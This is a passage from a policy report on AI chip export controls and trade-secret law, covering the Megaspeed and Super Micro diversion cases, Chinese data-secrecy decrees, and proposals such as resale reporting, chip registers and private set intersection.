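In the leading case, which didn't involve China, Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment. He then got secrets about TSMC's new 2-nanometre process from former colleagues, hoping to win equipment orders, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Prosecutors first brought charges in August 2025. On 27 April 2026, a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three TSMC engineers to between two and six years.

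According to Focus Taiwan (2026), this was the first case against a company under the Act. The court fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but allowed the fine to be suspended if the company paid NT$100 million in compensation. The company had also settled with TSMC and taken steps to prevent another leak, according to TVBS. The defendants could appeal.

Chen's sentence was about ten times as long as Ding's, and the court reached its verdict eight months after the first charges. The facts of the two cases differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that Taiwan's law is a better deterrent. But prosecutors could use Taiwan's law without proving that Chen meant to help a foreign government, the requirement that defeated the espionage charges against Ding.

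The Act might deter people from taking TSMC's methods to a Chinese factory that could then make its own AI chips. It is less suited to a case like Sophgo's, where the customer had no need to steal those methods.

### Comparing the two bodies of law

Export controls and trade-secret law overlap in who they punish, but they require different evidence and put different people in charge of a case.

| | Export controls | Trade-secret law |
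|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a case | The US government | The secret's owner or the US government |
| What they must prove | An export or transfer without a required licence; knowledge under some rules; wilfulness for a crime | That the information was secret and the defendant took, received or used it improperly; more for a crime |
| Speed | BIS can list a company without a trial | Courts often take years; emergency seizures and sanctions can be faster |
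| Main remedies | Fines, prison, export bans and licence requirements | Damages, injunctions, prison, import bans and sanctions |
| Conduct abroad | Covers controlled goods wherever they are | Generally needs an American offender or an act in the United States; sanctions do not |
| A shell company's owner | Liable if involved in the violation; BIS can also list the owner | Liable if involved in the theft or use; PAIPA also covers financial supporters |

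A trade-secret suit can help find a hidden owner because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, including emails and bank records that can expose a nominee. But a chip seller needs a genuine claim that someone took its secrets, and a shell company with no American assets can ignore the suit.

Criminal prosecutors can have trouble getting a foreign company to answer charges. In 2012 they charged Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, over the alleged theft of DuPont's method for making a white pigment. A judge repeatedly rejected their attempts to deliver the summons through an American affiliate, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. This problem contributed to a change in the federal rules in 2016. Pangang then claimed immunity as an arm of the Chinese state, and appeals courts rejected its arguments in 2021 and 2025.

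The trial finally began on 7 July 2026. Six days later, the Justice Department permanently dropped the case without giving a reason. Prosecutors had been able to arrest Walter Liew, the Californian engineer who sold Pangang the technology, because he was in the United States. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014.

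## Business secrecy as an obstacle to tracing

Trade-secret law does little to stop chip diversion and can protect the records that would expose it. A server maker knows the serial numbers and the delivery address, a reseller knows the next buyer, and a data-centre operator knows whether the machines arrived. An investigator with all three sets of records could often spot a front company quickly. But these firms usually treat customer lists, prices and shipment records as secret, and the law mostly supports them.

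### The companies' case for secrecy

Rivals could use a distributor's customer list to poach its customers. If the distributor's prices leaked, every customer would want the lowest one. An AI company's orders reveal how much computing power it will have next year, and a cloud company may not want thieves or saboteurs to know where its servers are.

Serial numbers look harmless, but they can reveal how much a company makes. If a maker numbers its servers in order from 1, and a rival has seen k of them at random with m as the highest number, the standard estimate of the total is

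m × (1 + 1/k) − 1.

If a maker numbers its servers consecutively from 1, a rival that had seen nine of them, the highest numbered 18,000, would estimate that the maker had built 19,999. Allied statisticians used this kind of reasoning in the Second World War to estimate that Germany had built 327 tanks in August 1942. German records later showed 342, whereas conventional intelligence had put the figure at about 1,550. A maker can prevent such estimates by numbering its servers randomly, which works just as well for tracing.

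Publication could also hurt innocent buyers. A young company that placed an unusual order could lose its bank and suppliers if its name appeared on a list of suspects.

These are good arguments against publishing the records, but much weaker ones against showing them to a regulator. An investigator rarely needs to know the exact price. Sales records also lose their commercial value faster than their value as evidence. A list of who bought H100s in 2023 would help a competitor very little today, but it could still identify the first buyer of a server found in Shanghai.

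### Who may see what in the United States

BIS can demand records from anyone subject to the export control statute, and a company can't refuse on the grounds that the records are secret. But BIS has to know whom to ask, and a reseller in another country may ignore the demand.

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 limits what BIS can pass on from licence applications, required reports and investigations. The government must withhold this information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

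| Record | Who holds it | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, prices and serial numbers | Makers and resellers | BIS, if it demands them |
| Licence applications and investigation files | BIS | Other enforcement agencies; congressional committees on request |
| Export filings for each shipment | The Census Bureau | Federal agencies, for official purposes such as export control |
| Annual licence reports | BIS and two congressional committees | The public may see only the totals |

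Congressional committees can't publish confidential material unless the full committee votes that withholding it is against the national interest. A separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, covers export filings. As a result, outside researchers have a harder time getting shipment records from the United States than from some other countries, which sell theirs to data companies.

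Journalists can't use the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to obtain information that section 1761(h) protects, because the Act exempts information protected by another statute. Other business records held by the government may fall under a separate exemption for confidential commercial information. That exemption became much broader in 2019, after a South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, asked how much each grocery store received in food-stamp payments. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Food Marketing Institute* describes the old test, under which a company generally had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

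The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) explains that the stores met both conditions, since the government had long used that promise to persuade them to take part. A chip seller's customer list would easily meet them too. Under the old test, a reporter could have argued that a three-year-old order no longer mattered to competitors. That argument is now weaker. However, a 2016 amendment still requires agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before they use this exemption.

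The U.S. Congress gets more information about export licensing than the public does. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires the Commerce Department to send two congressional committees an annual report on licence applications. For each application, the report lists the applicant, the end user and its location, the item, its estimated value and the decision. It also includes the results of end-use checks.

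The Commerce Department's first annual report to Congress on export licensing was due in August 2026. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that exporters worried about leaks because a lawsuit afterwards would not repair their reputation. The law firm Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* notes that committees could already request all of this information. An automatic report is still useful because committees no longer have to know what to ask for.

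For chip diversion, however, the report covers the wrong companies. It includes only buyers in a D:5 country that are also on the Entity List or the military end-user list. It would omit a Malaysian front company, or an unlisted Chinese company that applied for H200s. It would also miss smugglers, because they don't apply for licences.

Secrecy also prevents sellers from warning each other. BIS partly makes up for this by sometimes writing privately to individual exporters to name foreign parties that may be diverting goods, a practice it explained in July 2024. The letters let BIS warn an exporter without publishing the names, but a front company can still buy from a seller that got no letter.

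### China closes its company records

Foreign investigators used to look up Chinese companies in commercial databases that draw on official records. The best known, Wind, has data on more than 200 million enterprises, according to Bloomberg News' *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023). In late 2022 Wind told some customers that it was restricting what users outside mainland China could see. Zhu and Xie (2023) reported in *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* that the blocked data included companies' shareholding structures and ultimate controllers. A seller needs this information to apply the headquarters test to a Chinese group.

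Two rival databases, Qichacha and TianYanCha, also became unavailable to users abroad. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* reports that Qichacha began asking for a Chinese phone number, and that C4ADS had used Qichacha's data in a report on trade between China and Russia.

Wind's sales staff said they were following instructions from China's internet regulator, whose 2022 rules require security reviews before some data can leave the country. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said she was not aware of the situation. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the Taipei Times (2023), reported that another motive was American think tanks' use of public Chinese data to write about sensitive subjects, such as links between companies and the military. CNAS, one of those think tanks, later published Grunewald and Fist's paper on chip smuggling.

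Collecting the information in person became riskier too. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five local staff. The next month China widened its anti-espionage law to ban the transfer of any information related to national security. Chen and Pomfret report in *EU decries China consultancy crackdown as foreign corporate unease grows* that state media said investigations of consulting firms were meant to stop the theft of state secrets in areas such as defence.

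Every government protects military secrets, but the Chinese law is vague, so a researcher can't be sure whether asking who owns a server distributor is allowed. Since 2021, anyone who steals commercial secrets for a foreign organisation, or unlawfully provides them to one, can get more than five years in prison in a serious case. Another 2021 law forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without Beijing's approval.

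China has also punished some organisations that do this research. In December 2023 it froze any assets Kharon had in China and banned people there from dealing with the firm, according to Fortune (2023). *Ministry announces sanctions on US firm, individuals* (Wang, 2023) reports that the foreign ministry called this a response to American sanctions over Xinjiang and said Kharon had long collected sensitive information about the region. In October 2025 China put TechInsights, the firm that found the TSMC chip in Huawei's processor, on its unreliable entity list. The listing includes a ban on sending the firm data or sensitive information, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025).

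China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused TechInsights and other listed firms of cooperating with Taiwan on military technology, making "egregious statements" about China, and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which accusations applied to which firm. TechInsights can still take apart any Huawei product it can buy outside China, but Huawei sells its AI processors mainly in China.

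### The Chinese decrees of 2026

In April 2026 the Chinese government issued a decree on the security of industrial and supply chains. Article 13 lets the authorities act against anyone who breaks Chinese rules when collecting supply-chain information in China. The justice ministry said the decree filled a gap in Chinese law and that other countries had passed similar measures, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026).

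Lawyers disagree about how much Article 13 changes. The law firm CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* says the article creates no new prohibition and only connects this kind of research to existing security laws, though it may cover ordinary questionnaires. The Chinese firm Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* calls it a ban on unauthorised audits and a direct response to audits that foreign laws require. CMS's reading fits the text better, because Article 13 applies only where someone has broken another rule. But those rules are so broad that a company asking its Chinese supplier about resale may not feel much safer.

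A second decree that month forbids anyone to help carry out foreign measures that improperly apply outside the country that issued them. The justice ministry decides which measures count. A Chinese citizen or organisation that needs to comply with one can ask for permission, according to the text in Sinocism's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026). American chip controls are an obvious candidate because they apply worldwide. If the ministry named them, a Shenzhen parent company might break Chinese law by telling an American seller where its headquarters is.

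Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, warns that giving documents to American investigators could also bring Chinese countermeasures. *Global firms in China face supply-chain data rethink as laws collide* (Yang, 2026) reports that by August China had acted against the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group that audits factories, and that companies were reconsidering even routine supplier questionnaires. On 30 November, EconoTimes (2026) reported that American agencies had jointly warned that companies could face penalties in China for following US export controls.

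These measures stop some kinds of tracing much better than others. Steptoe's *Auditing the Auditors* contrasts factory auditors, who need a Chinese company to let them in, with Altana, a firm that maps supply chains from other countries' customs and company records. China can make Altana's maps less complete but can't stop the firm from making them. C4ADS still found restricted chips in Chinese procurement documents in 2026. Since most alleged smuggling routes pass through a third country, much of the evidence is outside China.

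A buyer that cites Chinese law as its reason for not naming its parent company may be telling the truth, but the refusal is still a red flag, and the seller can't ship without further inquiry. China's secrecy rules therefore make it harder for honest Chinese-owned companies to buy chips abroad.

### Sharing records without publishing them

Sellers could report each resale to BIS in confidence, giving the buyer's name, the delivery address and the serial numbers. BIS would see the whole chain of sales, but the original maker would not, so a reseller wouldn't have to worry about the maker selling directly to its customers. Section 1761(h) already protects information collected under a "reporting requirement", so Congress would not need to pass a new secrecy rule.

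The United States already traces resales of prescription drugs. Under a 2013 law, each seller passes its transaction records to the next company, and regulators can ask for them when they suspect a fake. Getting the electronic system working took more than ten years. Chip exporters already name the foreign recipient in their export filings, but nobody routinely collects records of later resales. If resellers had to report their sales, a smuggler would lie or file nothing, but the last company to report having the servers would have to explain where they went.

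A regulator could trace chips from the machine instead of the sale by keeping a register of serial numbers that records who holds each chip. A repair shop or second-hand buyer could enter a number and learn only whether there was a problem with that chip. The mobile phone industry runs a similar service for stolen phones. No government appears to have one for AI chips, but makers can apparently already trace the first sale, since Gigabyte said it had shipped the server found in Shanghai to Malaysia.

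The register would not be especially large. If Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3 percent of the world's computing power, the world has

660,000 ÷ 0.03 = 22 million H100-equivalents.

Many countries register more cars than that. The register would have to include the electronic identity of each chip as well as the label on the server, because a smuggler can move the chips to another machine or put the label on a dummy server. The register would also be a valuable target for spies, since it would show where most of the world's AI computing power is.

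Sellers could also use a method called private set intersection to compare their lists of suspicious buyers without showing each other the lists. Each seller adds a secret number when scrambling the names. If the names were scrambled only with a public formula, a rival could scramble every name in a company register and look for matches.

Suppose the public formula turns a buyer's registration number into 3. Seller A's secret is 5 and seller B's is 7, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. A raises 3 to the power of 5 and sends the result, 13, to B, who raises it to the power of 7 and gets 9. B raises 3 to the power of 7 and sends the result, 2, to A, who raises it to the power of 5 and also gets 9. The results match because the order of the powers doesn't matter:

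(3⁵)⁷ = (3⁷)⁵.

Real systems use enormous numbers, so neither seller can work out the other's unmatched entries. Each seller learns which buyers they share and, usually, the length of the other's list. Google has used the method with advertisers to measure how many people who saw an advertisement later bought something. Chip sellers do not appear to have tried it.

The method finds only exact matches, so its results depend on which details are compared. In the alleged Thai scheme, the same man placed orders for two companies. If he had taken the second order to another maker, comparing company names would not have linked the orders, but comparing the signers' names would have. A dishonest participant could also fill its list with guesses to discover a rival's customers, so someone would have to audit the lists.

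Banks have gone further by sharing the actual information. Since April 2024, six large banks in Singapore have used a platform run by the central bank to exchange details of customers who show several warning signs of misusing companies or trade finance. A special law protects the banks from claims that they broke customer confidentiality. Chip sellers would probably want similar protection, including from competition law, because agreements between rivals not to supply a customer may breach it.

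The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects anyone who confidentially gives a trade secret to an American official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other violation. A salesman at a Californian reseller could therefore send BIS the customer list that shows where the servers went, and his employer could not successfully sue him for revealing it. The list would remain secret from competitors and the public.

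That protection has existed for ten years, though its effect on export cases is hard to see because agencies rarely say who tipped them off. It doesn't cover giving the list to a journalist, and it doesn't by itself stop the employer from firing the employee. It may also not reach the people who know most about a diversion. A technician in Johor would need protection under Malaysian law, and an accountant in Shenzhen who sent the same list to BIS could go to prison.

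## Megaspeed and the Super Micro indictment

Megaspeed is the largest known case of suspected chip diversion. It is also unusually well documented, because reporters have seen a list of its contracts and American prosecutors have obtained messages about moving servers to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and nobody has charged it with a crime, but prosecutors now allege that other people smuggled servers on its behalf.

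### Three owners in 2023

AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) describes company filings that show who owns Megaspeed today. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that identified its earlier owners. The central figure is Huang Le, a Hong Kong resident also known as Alice Huang.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
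| 2015 | The company begins in Singapore as 7Road International | Filings |
| About March 2023 | 7Road Holdings, a Chinese gaming company, sells it to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company that Huang controls | Bloomberg |
| March 2023 | It changes its name to Megaspeed International | Filings |
| October 2023 | Swiftdata, its present owner, registers in Singapore | Filings |
| November 2023 | Huang Le Ltd. sells Megaspeed to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Peng, a Singapore citizen | Bloomberg; filings confirm that Swiftdata owns Megaspeed and that Tan is a director of both |
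| Four days after the sale | Megaspeed becomes an official Nvidia cloud partner | Bloomberg |

The filings don't show who paid for the company or who ran it. Press reports say Huang stepped down as managing director in the month of the sale. But she was the company's chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" when police investigated her in 2025, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

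American prosecutors refer to an unnamed "Owner-1" of Megaspeed. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Owner-1 is Huang, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). If she still owned the company after November 2023, the filings were misleading and Tan may have been her nominee. But prosecutors may be using "owner" loosely, or referring to the months when her company held the shares, and no court has ruled on the question.

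The evidence of Chinese investment is older or vaguer. Megaspeed had a Chinese parent while it belonged to 7Road Holdings. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, reports that corporate records connect it to "historical Chinese state investment" through a web of companies. C4ADS said only that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Past Chinese investment is a reason to look for current investment, but doesn't prove that it exists. Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China. Even if Nvidia was right about the shareholders, that would not establish who controlled the company.

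### Who paid for the servers

Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data used by Bloomberg. The shipments contained around 136,000 chips, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation.

Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. But the 2024 accounts show less than $1 million in cash spent on investments, so most of the money for the servers must have come from elsewhere, such as supplier credit, customers' deposits or subsidiaries.

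Internal records that Reuters reviewed point to the deposits. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes 110 entries worth about $13.3 billion, though that total includes loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. One entry from March 2025 is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules. The customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. That comes to

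$2.12 billion ÷ 615 ≈ $3.4 million per module.

Four months later Megaspeed ordered 249 Blackwell modules for $804 million, or about $3.2 million each, plus $136 million of components for them. If the two kinds of module are similar, Alibaba's deposit covered roughly the full price of the hardware. This would explain how a company with almost no money could buy so much. It also wouldn't require smuggling, since renting chips abroad was still generally legal.

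The records also include an agreement with Apex for 2,248 computing modules, exactly the number of servers with H200 chips that Megaspeed ordered from its supplier, so Megaspeed probably bought those servers for Alibaba. Reuters could not establish which orders the suppliers fulfilled, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone had the necessary licences.

Those servers came from Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership links to Inspur, the Chinese group that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023. The largest orders with Aivres total about $2.5 billion. An investigator who looked only at Megaspeed's owners would have missed both its main known customer and a major supplier's Chinese connection.

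The suspicion of smuggling comes from a different comparison. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, but it did find that the number of imported chips did not fit the data centres Megaspeed appeared to have. At about 10 kilowatts for eight chips, 136,000 chips need

136,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kilowatts = 170 megawatts,

before cooling. The largest data-centre agreement in the internal records, from May 2025, was for 96 megawatts. Megaspeed also leased space from several other operators, so this isn't proof of a shortfall. But a complete list of its leases and power bills could show whether it had room for all its chips, whoever owned it.

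### The American inquiry and Singapore's

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Singapore's police and customs service opened their own investigation in February 2025. The ministry says they did so without a request from any other country.

The two governments were investigating different offences. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so sending an American server to China isn't in itself a crime there, but lying to obtain the server can be. Companies under investigation had bought servers and shipped them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared.

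Singapore could use fraud law to act against possible diversion without adopting American policy. But fraud was hard to prove because much of the evidence was abroad. The police needed to know what the buyers had told their American supplier and where the servers went after Malaysia.

On 24 June 2025 BIS carried out a voluntary end-use check at Megaspeed, with Huang present. The ministry says Singapore first learned of American interest in her or the company through this check, when the US inquiry was at least five months old. The police interviewed Huang the same day and took her passport.

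Singapore complains that Super Micro, the Californian server maker, gave it only limited cooperation. Singapore asked American officials for help on 7 July 2025 and has repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025. By 12 November 2026 it had still received little help. American investigators were looking into people at Super Micro and may have held back to protect their own case, but neither government has given that explanation.

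In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they lacked enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore, and she left on 26 February. This is a police assessment, not a court's finding, but it is a good reason to distrust any document in which her role looks small.

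Megaspeed and six people remain under investigation, and none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four other people and four companies with offences that include fraud by false representation in buying servers. Each offence carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. According to AsiaOne, the case against the four people is unrelated to Megaspeed.

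Nvidia put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes. He is not related to Alice Huang. Some American officials suspect that she had links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

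The relationship matters to the export case mainly because an employee's knowledge can count as the company's knowledge. Investigators therefore have reason to ask what Jensen Huang learned about who ran Megaspeed and where its servers went.

On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to add seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Apex. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place. Licence applications for the seven now face a presumption of denial. The listing came roughly two years after the inquiry began and long after most of the known imports.

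### What prosecutors allege

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The indictment doesn't name the server maker, but Super Micro has since acknowledged that it is the company involved and blames "three rogue individuals".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers as though for its own use. The servers allegedly went through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. False documents allegedly identified Company-1 to Super Micro's compliance staff as the end user.

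Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, but they don't say that all of the servers did. At roughly $280,000 per server, the price in Earthmade's alleged first order, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers.

Prosecutors say the defendants then used thousands of non-working replicas to hide what they had done. They allegedly set some out in a warehouse for Super Micro's own audit in August 2025 and later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving labels and serial numbers onto the replicas.

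On 8 December 2026 a new indictment in the same case, *United States v. Liaw*, connected the scheme to Megaspeed. It added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman who allegedly paid for servers and arranged their shipment to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that Shao used his companies "as a front" to hide orders for Megaspeed and customers in China. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

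Company-1 and Megaspeed are probably different companies. Super Micro says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025, and it was still auditing Company-1 that August. But if prosecutors are right, the Super Micro and Megaspeed entries in Epoch AI's list of cases may partly describe the same network, so adding them together risks double counting.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. His plea supports the March account more than the later allegations about Shao and Megaspeed. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives. Neither Super Micro nor Megaspeed faces charges, and Megaspeed said in November that its business is "legitimate and lawful".

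The charges don't accuse Nvidia either. Nvidia maintains that it never knowingly sold to a company that diverted chips to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang told senators that leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That description fits Company-1's alleged buyers fairly well, but it fits Megaspeed less well because Megaspeed was an official Nvidia partner.

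Nvidia's assurances about Megaspeed have also been unreliable. In December 2025 it said that all of Megaspeed's chips were accounted for, but its audit late that year had failed to find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia says nearly all of those have since turned up. It is now cooperating with the government and has delayed a quarterly report while it looks into possible export violations.

### Which rules could have stopped it

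Two kinds of purchase need testing. Megaspeed bought servers in its own name, which may have been lawful. Other companies allegedly bought them for hidden customers, which would have been unlawful.

| Tool | Megaspeed's own purchases | Alleged purchases through other companies | When it could first have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent rule | No; no known owner was listed | Only if listed companies owned half of the buyer | September 2025, for six weeks |
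| Headquarters test | Possibly, if Huang ran the company from Hong Kong | Added little; exports to China already needed a licence | November 2023 |
| Register of owners | Might have named Huang, but only to officials | Might have named Shao, if he owned the buyer | October 2023 |
| Trade-secret law | No | No | Never |
| Seller's duty | Would have raised questions about money and power | Insiders allegedly supplied false answers | Late 2023 |
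| Inspection | Could have counted the chips | Yes, if inspectors had tested the machines | After the first deliveries |

The 50 percent rule would not have affected Megaspeed's rise even if it had existed before September 2025, because Megaspeed's owner of record was a Singapore company that was not then on the list. The rule would be more useful if it returned. Swiftdata and Megaspeed are now on the list, so BIS would not have to name each new subsidiary, as it did with those in Malaysia and Thailand. But the rule would not cover a new company that Tan or Huang owned personally, or an American company such as Aivres.

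The headquarters test comes closer. BIS published it in October 2023, the month Swiftdata was formed, and it took effect on 17 November, within weeks of the sale. Under 7Road Holdings, Megaspeed had a Chinese parent. Under Huang Le Ltd., the result would have depended on where Huang ran that company, and the test treats Hong Kong like the mainland. After the sale, the company at the top was Singaporean on paper. Given the timing, someone may have arranged the sale with the new rule in mind, but the partnership with Nvidia is another possible reason, and there is no public evidence of the motive.

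Paper ownership would not necessarily decide the question. If a court applied the nerve-centre approach, officials could cite Singapore's statement that Megaspeed's chief executive and chairperson "was not based in Singapore" to argue that the real head office was in Hong Kong. They would still need evidence of where she and the other managers made decisions. They would also have to show that the seller knew this. A seller who read the filings in 2024 would have found a Singapore company with a Singaporean director and a Singaporean parent.

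Singapore's register of beneficial owners should have listed Huang if she controlled the company, with or without shares. Police could check the register from the day Swiftdata was formed, but Super Micro and Nvidia could not. Its information on Megaspeed is not public. Someone who understated her role to detectives might well have done the same on a form. The separate registers of nominees did not open until June 2025. The public company filings already showed the quick changes of name, owner and director.

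Trade-secret law is almost irrelevant to the case. Nobody alleges that Megaspeed or Shao took a chip design, and the suppliers were apparently paid.

Sellers had a duty to ask about warning signs from the start. In late 2023, a seller could have asked how a company with no revenue would pay for its orders. If the company had answered that Alibaba was paying to rent the chips, that arrangement would have been lawful at the time, so the seller should then have asked where the servers would run and whether the building had enough power. If BIS had required a licence for Malaysia and Indonesia then, as it has since 19 November 2026, it could have demanded those answers before the chips left.

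Super Micro eventually blocked Megaspeed. Shao had visited Super Micro's California office with Liaw in about January 2025, the month before the block. It is not clear which of Shao's alleged orders for Megaspeed came after the block, but any that did would show that a refused customer can buy through another company. The compliance staff were also at a disadvantage if a co-founder was helping to prepare the documents they were checking. Liaw's knowledge may count as Super Micro's, so the company could face a civil penalty even if prosecutors never charge it.

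Inspections were the most likely way to expose the alleged purchases through Company-1, but they came late. By the August 2025 audit, the $510 million of servers had been gone for about three months. An earlier inspection might have stopped some of them from leaving, and even in August a thorough one could have prevented further orders.

The replicas allegedly carried genuine-looking labels, so reading serial numbers was not enough to detect them. They also didn't work, so an inspector could have tested for this by turning on twenty machines chosen at random and checking the identity of their chips. The boxed servers in Company-1's warehouse should have prompted that test anyway, because a company that has spent $2.5 billion on AI servers loses money every week it leaves them unused.
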